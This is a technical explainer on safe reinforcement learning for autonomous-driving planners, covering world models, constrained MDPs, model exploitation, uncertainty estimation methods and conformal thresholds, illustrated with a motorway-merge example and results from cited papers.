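# Safe reinforcement learning for driving: planning with uncertainty estimates and optimizing trajectories in a learned latent space

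## How a learned driving planner works and how it goes wrong

A car's planner is the software that decides where the car goes over the next few seconds. Engineers used to write planners as sets of rules. In a learned planner, neural networks trained on recorded or simulated driving do some or all of the planning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which software improves its decisions by pursuing a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning for driving is the study of how to train a planner so that the car makes good progress and stays within stated safety limits.

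Many learned planners contain a world model, which learns to predict how the scene will change given the car's actions. The planner tests a plan in this model before the car carries it out. If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous plan ends well, the car may follow that plan, because the planner has no other information about the future. One line of research estimates how reliable the model's predictions are and restricts the plan accordingly. Another, latent trajectory optimization, uses a network to compress scenes or manoeuvres into short numerical codes and searches for a plan among those codes. This reduces the computation needed for the search and changes which plans it can find.

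### One planning cycle

A car on a slip road must merge into dense traffic before its lane ends. A van drives alongside, and a small car follows close behind the van. The merging car's planner repeats the same cycle several times a second.

A learned driving planner starts with the state, a description of the scene at one moment. *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) uses 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings from Interstate 80. Its state consists of an overhead image, with lane markings and neighbouring cars drawn as rectangles, plus the car's own position and velocity. An action is a pair of numbers, one for acceleration or braking and one for the change in steering angle. A state like this doesn't include other drivers' intentions, so *UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021) gives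 its planner the last several observations, from which a network can partly infer what a driver is about to do.

The planner then evaluates three candidate plans. The car could accelerate and enter ahead of the van, drop back into the gap behind it, or brake and wait. For each plan, the world model predicts a sequence of future states, called a rollout. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines such a model as a probability distribution over the next $H$ states given the present state and a sequence of actions, $p(x_{t+1:t+H} \mid x_t, a_{t:t+H-1})$. The dependence on actions is essential to this definition. A network that generates a convincing video of the motorway is useless for choosing between plans if it shows the same gap behind the van whatever the merging car does.

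The planner then scores each rollout. A reward is a number for something desirable at one step, such as progress, and a cost is a number for something undesirable, such as closeness to another vehicle. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, scores a predicted future by multiplying a weighted average of time margin, progress and comfort by a safety term between 0 and 1. A predicted collision lowers the safety term, and an earlier collision lowers it more, so fast progress cannot make up for a crash.

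Finally, the car executes only the first action of the winning plan, and the planner starts again from a new observation. This method is called model-predictive control. Replanning limits the harm from a wrong prediction because each cycle starts from current sensor data rather than the previous forecast. It helps less when the first action already commits the car to a maneuver, such as by putting its front wheels over the lane marking.

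A planner can run part of the cycle during training instead of on the road. Henaff and colleagues use their world model only to train a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to an action or a trajectory. They adjust the policy until its rollouts have low predicted cost, and it then drives without the model. UMBRELLA uses its world model while driving. It takes candidate actions from a policy that imitates recorded drivers, adds random noise to them, rolls them out in the model, and averages the resulting plans with weights that grow exponentially with predicted return. In the Interstate 80 environment, the trained policy avoided collisions in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for UMBRELLA. However, adding a term to the reward requires retraining the policy, while UMBRELLA needs no retraining.

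### What "safe" means

The usual formal statement of a safety requirement is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function $r$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action. The constrained version adds a cost function $c$ and a limit $d$. In the notation of Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, the task for a policy $\pi$ is

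$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cumulative cost is at most $d$. A common method replaces the reward with $r - \lambda c$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost is penalized. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy's expected cumulative cost is above $d$ and lowers it when that cost is below $d$.

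The constraint limits only the expected cost, so it can permit occasional collisions. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, with no discounting and $d = 0.001$, a policy that crashes in one merge out of a thousand satisfies the constraint, though few passengers would call it safe. With several limits, the best policy may have to randomize, for instance between a bold merge and a timid one, to use exactly the cost it is allowed. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast the expected-cost constraint with an instantaneous one, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles at every time step. An instantaneous constraint is much harder to learn, and builders often enforce it with a separate safety filter, a component that replaces a proposed action if it could lead to failure. Limits on the probability of an unsafe event fall between these two types, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*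 (2026) lists them beside expected and state-by-state limits.

A second difficulty is that the expectation in the constraint is over real traffic, but a planner can only compute it over the traffic its world model predicts. A plan that satisfies the limit in the model may therefore exceed it on the road.

The word "safe" also leaves open when the limit applies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field by constraints that hold "during the learning and/or deployment processes", but safety during training is different from safety after deployment. A policy can crash ten thousand times in a simulator without harming anyone and may still drive well afterwards. A policy that learns from a fixed set of recordings is also harmless in training because it never controls a car, but this doesn't assure that it will be safe on the road. For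 planners trained in either way, safety after deployment is the hard part.

### Four ways to get a planner

Imitation learning is the simplest approach. The builder records expert drivers and trains a policy to reproduce their actions, which turns driving into ordinary supervised learning. The simplest form is called behaviour cloning. In online reinforcement learning, the policy acts, collects rewards and improves by trial and error, in practice inside a simulator. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) cites CaRL and GIGAFlow as driving systems of this type, which need no expert but depend on handcrafted rewards. Offline reinforcement learning also uses rewards, but the policy must improve from a fixed set of recorded data, without trial and error. According to Diehl and colleagues, its advantage is that it can do better than the recorded drivers, whereas imitation can only recover their behaviour.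 Planning with a learned model, the cycle described above, can be combined with any of these methods.

Driving planners labelled as reinforcement learning can rely heavily on imitation. UMBRELLA describes its method as offline reinforcement learning, but its candidate plans come from a cloned policy, and it uses a learned estimate of later rewards only to account for what happens after the last predicted step. This makes it close to an imitation learner with a planner added. The Wisconsin system goes further in that direction. Its world model learns from video, two existing driving policies propose the trajectories, and a reward is used only to choose between them. The planner can still greatly improve results. UMBRELLA's cloned policy, driving alone, failed in every test episode on the motorway and at a simulated intersection. At the intersection it stopped and did not pull away again, which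 the paper attributes to causal confusion, where a policy mistakes something that merely accompanies the recorded drivers' actions for their cause. With the planner, the same policy succeeded in 60% of motorway episodes and 63% of intersection episodes.

### Distribution shift and compounding error

Behaviour cloning also has a more general weakness, called distribution shift, which researchers have known about for decades. The policy trains on states that human drivers visited, but when it drives, its own actions determine which states it reaches. Suppose it steers a few centimetres too far left during the merge. The recordings hold few examples of that position, so its next action is likely to be slightly worse, and the one after that worse again. *DriveMLP* (2026) restates a known result that if a cloned policy has per-step error $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states, its total performance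 over $T$ steps falls short of the expert's by at most $2T^2\epsilon$. This bound quadruples when the drive is twice as long.

That is only an upper limit, but the measured effects are large. In the tests by Henaff and colleagues, a cloned policy reached the end of the road segment in 7.3% of attempts, while a policy that kept speed and direction constant reached it in 16.2%. The other cars in this test replay their recorded paths and do not react to the controlled car, which makes the task harder than real traffic, but both policies were tested under the same conditions. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) shows the shift directly for SimLingo, a widely used camera-based driving model. When SimLingo itself drives, the time to collision with other road users is much lower than in its training data. A low error on held-out recordings is therefore necessary evidence of driving ability, but *Imitation Learning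 for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) stresses that it is not sufficient.

World models have the same weakness. During training, the model usually predicts each next state from a recorded past, but in a rollout it predicts from its own earlier output. *Flow-ERD* (2026) describes this difference for learned traffic simulators. If the predicted van is half a metre out of place after one second, the model computes the following car's reaction to the wrong position, and the error spreads to every vehicle nearby. Diehl and colleagues train their model on five-step rollouts to reduce this effect.

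### Model exploitation

Prediction errors do more harm than they would if they fell at random, because a planner searches for the plan with the best predicted score. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the second case is called model exploitation.

For example, suppose a builder has records of merges into gaps of 40, 30 and 20 metres, with costs of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 based on how hard the car behind had to brake. Shorter gaps have lower costs because drivers accepted them only when traffic was crawling. The line cost = 0.01 × gap in metres − 0.10 fits these records perfectly. For a gap of 5 metres it gives −0.05, which is lower than the zero cost of a harmless merge. An optimizer that can consider any gap will prefer this one to any in the records, even though it leaves a 4.5-metre car only half a metre of room. Testing on more recorded merges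 would not reveal the fault, because drivers never tried such a gap.

Henaff and colleagues trained one policy only to minimize predicted cost, and another with an added penalty for uncertainty in the world model's predictions.

| Training | Predicted cost | Model uncertainty | Success rate | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost only | 0.05 | 1081.2 | 0% | 14.9 m |
| With uncertainty penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 73.5% | 168.8 m |

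The first policy looked more than twice as good inside the model but never completed the road segment. According to the paper, fixed data make this worse because no new data arrive to correct the model. A policy that can act in the real environment will reach the states about which the model is too optimistic, and the data it collects there will correct the model.

Models trained on driving data tend to err toward safe outcomes, because recorded dangerous situations nearly always end with the human driver avoiding a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested two published world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 accident scenes, starting half a second before impact. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. A model trained on accident videos as well as routine driving reached 86%, with false collisions in 8% of uneventful clips from the same accident collection.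 The 86% is probably inflated, because the model's training videos also came from that collection. The poor results for Vista and GEM are more reliable. Most often, they failed because the generated car departed from the specified trajectory, for example by stopping, so the video showed the outcome of a different plan from the one being tested.

Six trials with a research van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart showed the effect on planning. A human drove, and the system only chose between two trajectories at selected moments. Once the dummy was crossing, the system chose braking in 30% of cases when it used Vista and in every case when it used the new model.

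Can a better model remove the problem? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a discouraging answer. It counts a model as exploitable if there are two policies that the model ranks one way and reality ranks the other way, say a bold merge above a patient one. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that such a pair exists on any sufficiently rich set of policies, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or the ranking is trivial. This does not mean that an optimizer will find the pair, or that the misranking is serious. For misrankings larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in both the model and reality, the paper derives a safe planning horizon. With per-step rewards between 0 and 1,

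$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the model's largest error in next-state probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ this gives 11 steps, or about a second at ten steps per second. A model a hundred times more accurate gives 101 steps. But $\delta$ is the maximum over all states and actions, so a single region without data can push it close to 1, and the guarantee then shrinks to two steps.

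Henaff and colleagues, however, found that policies improved much more with longer rollouts. The two results are compatible if the uncertainty penalty kept those rollouts where the model's error was small, as it is meant to. Overestimates can also have causes other than the planner exploiting model errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that all planners in a simulated navigation task predicted returns about 2 points higher than they received. A gradient-based optimizer and a random-sampling planner overestimated by nearly the same amount, so the more likely source was the value function, which had been fitted optimistically.

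Even with a perfect model, a planner can fail if the reward is wrong, and estimates of model uncertainty won't detect this problem. On the motorway data, UMBRELLA and the three other model-based methods that Diehl and colleagues compared all earned a higher average reward than the human drivers but crashed more often.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty about the 5-metre gap is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of training data and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the unpredictability of traffic itself. The van driver may yield or close the gap, and more recordings of similar vans would only improve the estimate of how often each happens, without showing what this driver will do.

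Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different treatment. Aleatoric uncertainty requires a model that can predict several futures. A model that predicts only one tends to average them, so it predicts that a van will half yield when the driver will either yield or keep going. Diehl and colleagues compared UMBRELLA with an otherwise identical planner that used a single-future model. In 30 test scenarios at a simulated intersection, UMBRELLA succeeded 63% of the time and the other planner 27%. Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to distrust the prediction altogether. A planner that confuses the two may never merge because human drivers are unpredictable, or may proceed without extra caution into a situation absent from its data.

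### Planning in a latent space

A colour frame at the modest resolution used in the Wisconsin study, 512 by 320 pixels, contains almost half a million numbers, few of which matter to a merge. A network can compress such input into much shorter codes, and the space of these codes is called a latent space. A model that uses one usually has three components. An encoder turns the observation into a code, $z_t = e(o_t)$. A dynamics model predicts the next code from the current one and the car's action, $z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$. A decoder turns codes back into something people or other software can read, such as an image, a map of occupied space or a trajectory. A rollout applies $f$ repeatedly, and a planner may score the codes without decoding them.

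Codes can also represent things other than scenes. In UMBRELLA, the code represents which of several futures occurs, and the planner holds it fixed over a whole rollout on the assumption that a driver's style does not change from one moment to the next. In *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) describe compression and efficient rollouts as the main attractions of latent spaces, and attribute the drift of long predictions partly to how the codes represent structure and change over time. Compression also creates a safety risk, because if the encoder drops a motorcycle between the lanes, no score computed from the code can take it into account.

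### The choices a builder faces

A builder first needs to measure how well the data support each prediction, because most of the later safeguards depend on that measure. The builder then has to define what counts as unsafe and limit how often or how badly a plan may risk it. Training has to keep the policy in situations where the model is reliable. Even then, models trained on the same task will sometimes disagree about whether a van will yield, for example, so the planner needs a rule for handling disagreement.

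In a latent-space planner, what the codes represent determines which dangers the planner can still detect, and the search method determines how far a plan may stray from the codes that real driving produced. A check outside the latent space must then review the finished plan before it reaches the steering. Finally, the choice of test can change the result. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that on nuPlan, a benchmark for driving planners, planners rank differently in open-loop scoring, which compares a plan with a recording or scores it without carrying it out, and in closed-loop tests, where the planner's actions affect what happens next.

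## Estimating how far the driving model can be trusted

The merging car has now entered its lane behind another vehicle. Its planner uses five world models, all trained for the same task, to predict what the gap to that vehicle will be in one second. Suppose that in a familiar scene the models predict 12.0, 12.4, 11.8, 12.2 and 11.6 metres. In a strange scene, where the vehicle ahead is a tractor with a wide load, they predict 6, 15, 11, 18 and 10 metres. The mean is 12 metres in both scenes, so a planner that used only the mean would treat them alike.

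### Splitting the variance

Each model can also output a variance, which expresses how unpredictable the traffic looks to that model alone. If model $k$ of $K$ predicts a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$, and all models have equal weight, the variance of the combined prediction is

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The first term is the average variance within the models and estimates aleatoric uncertainty, while the second is the variance between the models and estimates epistemic uncertainty. In the familiar scene, the predictions differ from their mean by 0, 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.4 metres. The squares add up to 0.40, and dividing by five gives an epistemic variance of 0.08 square metres. In the strange scene, the squares add up to 86, which gives 17.2. If every model also predicts a variance of 1 for the traffic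 itself, the total is 1.08 in the familiar scene and 18.2 in the strange one, and the epistemic share rises from 7% to 95%.

For a position on the road, the variance becomes a two-by-two covariance matrix. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) computes this matrix for cars on a motorway, separating disagreement about how far a car will travel from disagreement about which lane it will be in.

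The split can fail if each model outputs only one future. When a van driver may either yield or keep going, some models may settle on the first outcome and some on the second. Their disagreement then looks epistemic, although more data would not remove it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore compare the models' whole predicted distributions. They compute the entropy, a measure of spread, of the average of these distributions and subtract the average entropy of the individual ones. The result is zero when all models output the same distribution, however wide it is. For two models with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the formula reduces to

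$$D = \ln 2 - \ln\!\big(1+e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}\big).$$

If the means are 2 metres apart and each model has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, $D$ is 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69. With a standard deviation of 3 metres, $D$ is only 0.05, because the 2-metre difference is within each model's predicted spread.

### Deep ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights and train separately on the same data. The networks converge to different solutions that fit the training data about equally well, but training does not force them to agree elsewhere, so their predictions tend to differ in unfamiliar scenes. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) calls ensembles heuristic but adds that they often outperform methods with a stronger theoretical basis.

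The main drawback of an ensemble is the added computation, since every prediction requires a pass through every network. A planner that tests 256 plans over 30 steps evaluates a single model 7,680 times per cycle and five models 38,400 times, although parallel hardware offsets part of the extra time. Seo and colleagues instead train one full world model and attach about five small networks that each predict only the next latent code. This takes much less computation, but the small networks all depend on the same encoder, so they all lack any information it drops.

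Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout also applies it while the car drives, running the network several times on the same input and using the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. The method needs no more training or storage than a single network, but its run time grows with the number of passes.

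Monte Carlo dropout gives less reliable estimates than an ensemble. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), dropout underestimates epistemic uncertainty in practice, while ensembles have consistently done better when the test data differ from the training data. *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025), which deals with particle paths and not traffic, found that dropout gave larger estimates than an ensemble where uncertainty was low and smaller ones in a region where it was high. If the same happened in driving, a threshold would stop the car in ordinary scenes and let it continue in strange ones. A rough estimate can still prevent gross errors. Henaff and colleagues used dropout to compute an uncertainty penalty, and without that penalty their policy never completed the road segment.

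### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one pass. Instead of a single mean and variance, it outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, apply this to the future positions of road users. For each coordinate their network outputs a predicted position $\gamma$ and three further numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from which

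$$U_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad U_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} .$$

The number $\nu$ works roughly like a count of the observations that support the predicted position, so a larger $\nu$ means less epistemic uncertainty.

The network treats the choice between manoeuvres in a similar way. It outputs a number $\alpha_k$ for each of $K$ possible manoeuvres. A manoeuvre's probability is its $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all $K$ numbers, and the uncertainty about these probabilities is $K/\sum_k \alpha_k$. If the outputs for "yields" and "keeps going" are 50 and 50, each has a probability of one half and the uncertainty is 0.02, which means the data support the even odds. Outputs of 1 and 1 give the same probabilities but an uncertainty of 1, because there is almost no evidence either way.

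Marvi and colleagues report 5.6 milliseconds per prediction, almost nine times faster than methods that need several passes. Those methods therefore take about 50 milliseconds, half the time available to a planner that replans ten times a second. *ELLIPSE* (2026), which predicts waypoints for mobile robots, describes dropout and ensembles as too slow for real-time use. Evidential estimates are also attractive for their speed inside a planner such as MUARL, one of the latent search methods below.

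The weakness comes from the training loss used by Marvi and colleagues, whose main term depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through the quantity $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha=3$, $\beta=2$ and $\nu=10$, the aleatoric variance is 1.0 and the epistemic variance is 0.1. With $\alpha=3$, $\beta=0.2$ and $\nu=0.1$, the two values swap, but $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$ is still 2.2, so the main term is the same for every recorded position. The recorded data alone therefore cannot determine how much of the total uncertainty is epistemic. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* describes this as a general problem of evidential methods. Marvi and colleagues add two penalties that do depend on $\nu$, so the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty partly reflects the weights a builder gives them.

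### Value estimates

Many policies trained by reinforcement learning contain a value network, which predicts the return that will follow an action. A distributional value network predicts the whole distribution of returns, for instance as a set of quantiles. Suppose one merge always earns a return of 8, while another earns 10 in 95% of cases and −30 in the other 5%. Both have a mean of 8, but the predicted distribution shows that the second merge occasionally goes very badly. Predicting the distribution requires only a single pass through the network. However, its spread describes variation in the recorded outcomes, so it is mainly aleatoric. In an unfamiliar scene, the network may output a narrow distribution around a wrong value.

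A builder can train several value networks to estimate epistemic uncertainty about returns. In *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) train each network on a bootstrapped dataset, made by drawing recorded trajectories at random with replacement until the set is as large as the original. On average, each set omits about 37% of the trajectories. If only one trajectory shows a cyclist crossing against the lights, roughly a third of the networks train without it, and their predictions for such a scene are likely to differ from the others'.

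Zhou and colleagues use these networks to compare the learned policy with a simpler baseline policy, and test the method on a left turn across oncoming traffic. They estimate the probability that the learned policy's action is better as the fraction of networks that assign it a higher value, so nine networks out of ten gives 0.9. The car uses the learned policy only if this fraction exceeds a set threshold and the average predicted value is at least as high as the baseline's. The method also checks how much training data the state has, because the fraction means little where there are hardly any data. Bootstrapping cannot reveal a hazard that is absent from the original data, since every resampled set lacks it too.

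### Density models and REDOUBT

A density model measures how common a scene is in the training data, whereas the estimators above measure the spread of a prediction. It fits a probability distribution to the latent codes of training scenes, and a new scene with a low probability counts as out-of-distribution. This method needs only one planner and a comparatively small density model.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *REDOUBT*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference of 2025, apply this approach to driving planners. Their density model uses flow matching. A network learns a velocity field $u_t$ that gradually moves random points from a simple starting distribution, at time 0, to the positions of real latent codes, at time 1. To score a new code $z_1$, the method runs the field backwards to find the starting point $z_0$ and then computes

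$$\log p_1(z_1) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot u_t(z_t)\,dt .$$

The integral corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space along the way. For example, the density halves where the flow doubles the volume. The final score combines this log-density with a measure of the planner's confidence, which is high when the planner rates some of its candidate trajectories much higher than others.

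A second network evaluates the plan rather than the scene, predicting whether the chosen trajectory will lead to an at-fault collision or leave the drivable area, and how far it will differ from what a human driver would do. Real violations are rare in the data, so the method computes the training labels from geometry. It covers the car's outline with circles and measures the distance from each circle to the nearest obstacle or road edge along the trajectory. The penalty for being too close grows exponentially for obstacles and linearly for road edges, and a trajectory with a high total penalty counts as a violation. REDOUBT accepts a plan only if the scene looks familiar and the plan looks safe.

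For the test, Wang and colleagues split nuPlan's 73 labelled scenario types by frequency. The planners trained only on the more common half, which makes up 95% of the data, so these types counted as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. Averaged over four planners, an unfamiliar scene was scored as more suspicious than a familiar one 85% of the time in open-loop tests and 82% of the time in closed-loop tests with reacting traffic. The best competing methods reached about 76% in both. The extra computation took 3 to 11 milliseconds.

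This is a clear improvement, but a car still could not rely on the alarm alone. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar scenes, between 55% and 61% of unfamiliar scenes also passed. In 1,000 scenes with reacting traffic, of which 950 were familiar and 50 unfamiliar, the alarm would go off in about 48 familiar scenes and 19 unfamiliar ones, and would miss the other 31 unfamiliar scenes. Some of these misses may be harmless, because a rare scenario type can still closely resemble a common one. The second network has similar limits. When set to catch 95% of at-fault collisions, it also raised an alarm in about 60% of the runs without such a collision.

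Wang and colleagues also report that the two checks together find 90.5% of potentially unsafe cases, compared with 65.7% and 55.3% for two existing methods. But this figure counts every unfamiliar scene as unsafe, even if the car drove through it without a violation. Only 1.2 of the 90.5 percentage points come from violations in familiar scenes. The figure also measures only recall, so a system that rejected every plan would score 100%.

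Density models on latent codes can also miss errors in the world model's predictions. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car whose world model has no data on driving into a certain obstacle. When they roll the model forward into that obstacle, it predicts that the car jumps to a safe place elsewhere, and the resulting latent code looks normal. They therefore measure the uncertainty of the current code and action together, not just how normal the next code looks.

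### Comparing estimators on driving data

Marvi and colleagues compared several estimators on Argoverse 2, a collection of 250,000 recorded traffic scenarios. All of them build on HiVT, a trajectory predictor that already outputs a spread for each position. "Error regression" trains a separate network to predict HiVT's error. The first column below is the average distance in metres between predicted and true positions, weighted by the probability of each predicted trajectory. The second is the average error that remains as the test replaces predictions with the true positions, starting with the most uncertain. Lower is better, and replacing predictions in random order would give about half the value in the first column.

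| Estimator | Position error | Average remaining error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT's own spread | 2.91 | 1.13 | 0.39 |
| Error regression | 2.91 | 1.09 | 0.37 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.44 | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.20 | 1.19 | 0.37 |
| Evidential, positions only | 2.87 | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| Evidential, positions and manoeuvres | 2.98 | 1.16 | 0.39 |

The estimators are about equally good at identifying which predictions are wrong, since their ratios in the last column are nearly equal. The ratio, calculated here from the other two columns, corrects for differences in the predictors' accuracy. The second column alone seems to favour the evidential network and error regression, because a more accurate predictor leaves less error whatever order the test uses. With the error of only the closest predicted trajectory, the ratios range from 0.35 to 0.39 and HiVT's own spread does best.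 The evidential network's clearer advantages are its speed and its better-calibrated probabilities for the different manoeuvres.

HiVT's own spread reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, yet it performs as well as the other estimators. This is plausible because the test scenes resemble the training scenes, where most of the error comes from the unpredictability of traffic. The comparison therefore doesn't show which estimator would work best in scenes unlike the training data, where a planner most needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

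High uncertainty also doesn't necessarily mean a large error. In the examples that Marvi and colleagues examined, uncertainty was highest where road users had to react to each other, such as a car near a pedestrian. The largest errors occurred in fast, straight driving, where a small mistake in speed adds up over distance. The uncertainty scores still helped the researchers choose training data. They took a model trained on half of Argoverse 2 and added another quarter of the dataset. Choosing the most uncertain scenes reduced the position error to 2.77 metres, compared with 2.92 for a random choice and 2.87 for training on the full dataset.

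There is less evidence that better uncertainty estimates improve driving itself. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates many candidate trajectories and estimates uncertainty from their spread. A simple rule based on this spread raised the driving score by 1.7% in closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator.

### When all the models are wrong together

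Disagreement between models reveals only the errors that they do not share. Suppose model $k$ predicts

$$\mu_k = y + b + \varepsilon_k ,$$

where $y$ is the true gap, $b$ is an error common to all the models and $\varepsilon_k$ is an error specific to model $k$. Subtracting the models' mean removes both $y$ and $b$, so the variance between models depends only on the $\varepsilon_k$. If five models predict 11.9, 12.1, 12.0, 12.2 and 11.8 metres and the true gap is 7 metres, the variance is only 0.02. This is lower than in the familiar scene at the start, although every model is wrong by about 5 metres.

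Models can share errors because they have the same training data, sensors or architecture. If all recordings come from dry roads, every model learns the braking distances of dry roads. If low sun hides brake lights from the camera, none of the models can respond to them. Networks with the same architecture can also extrapolate beyond the data in the same wrong way. Averaging over more models of the same kind reduces the contribution of the $\varepsilon_k$ but leaves the shared error $b$ unchanged.

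In latent world models, disagreement can also fall while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They used a recurrent state-space model, a common type of latent world model, and trained five additional networks to predict its next latent code. They then rolled the model forward for 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar starting states and replayed the same actions in the simulator to see what would really happen.

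The error in predicted body positions grew whether rollouts started from familiar or unfamiliar states. Disagreement among the five networks stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states, while from unfamiliar states it started high but quickly fell to the same low level. Berger and colleagues' explanation is that the predicted codes are drawn toward regions with plenty of training data, where the networks agree. The model also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave. In driving, a rollout that starts with a dangerous swerve might gradually turn into an ordinary drive down the lane. Averaging disagreement over this rollout would dilute the early warning, so it is safer for a planner to use the highest value. But that doesn't help when the starting state is familiar, because disagreement never rises. The tasks did not include traffic, and the researchers describe their evidence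 that codes are drawn toward well-sampled regions as observations rather than definitive findings.

Developers can look for shared errors before the car drives. One way is to leave a whole condition, such as rain, roundabouts or one city, out of the training data and then test the models on it. If their error rises while their disagreement stays low, the ensemble cannot detect that kind of change. Models with different architectures, sensors or data sources are less likely to share an error, and one of them can be a simple physical model of braking.

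The most direct test on the road is to compare each prediction with what happens next. If the models predicted a gap of 12 metres and one second later the radar measures 7 metres, the models were wrong, however closely they agreed. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), by Cao and Bansal, an ensemble's disagreement barely changed when a simulated car reached a slippery patch, while the measured prediction error rose sharply. However, this check reveals an error only after the car has acted, and it tests predictions only for the plan the car followed, not for the plans it rejected.

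### Turning a score into a threshold

None of the raw scores comes with a threshold at which a planner should stop trusting its model. A disagreement of 0.3 may be normal for one ensemble but a sign of unreliable predictions in another. Split conformal prediction sets the threshold using data held out from training.

Suppose a builder records the absolute error in the predicted gap for each of 99 held-out merges, and wants a threshold that the error in the next merge will exceed at most 5% of the time. The builder sorts the $n$ recorded errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of exceeding the threshold. Here the position is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest error.

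The proof assumes that the next merge and the 99 recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. The world model doesn't have to be accurate, and the errors don't have to follow any particular distribution, but a poor model produces a large threshold. A stricter error rate requires more held-out merges, with at least 999 needed for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

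If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the planner can treat a predicted gap of 12 metres as anything from 10.2 to 13.8 metres. This margin is the same in every scene. To make it vary, the builder can divide each error by the ensemble's standard deviation before sorting. The margin is then the resulting threshold multiplied by the standard deviation. If the threshold is 2.5, the margin is 0.7 metres in the familiar scene at the start, where the standard deviation is 0.28 metres, and over 10 metres in the strange scene, where it is 4.1 metres.

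The guarantee is an average over all merges. If 90% of merges are easy and the threshold holds in 99% of them, it may hold in only 59% of the difficult ones and still reach 95% overall. The meaning of the guarantee also depends on the score. Seo and colleagues apply conformal prediction to ensemble disagreement, using only familiar data. This limits how often a familiar step triggers an alarm, but it does not guarantee that an unfamiliar step will trigger one.

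Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in driving. At ten frames per second, 99 consecutive frames cover about ten seconds, perhaps all behind the same calm driver. The errors in these frames are nearly identical, so together they provide little more information than one observation. When that driver brakes hard, the next frame is not a random draw from the same collection. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole trajectories. With 99 recorded drives, a builder could find the error that only 5% of each drive's frames exceed, then use the 95th smallest of these values as the threshold. For a new drive from the same source, there is then at least a 95% probability that no more than 5% of its frames have errors above the threshold.

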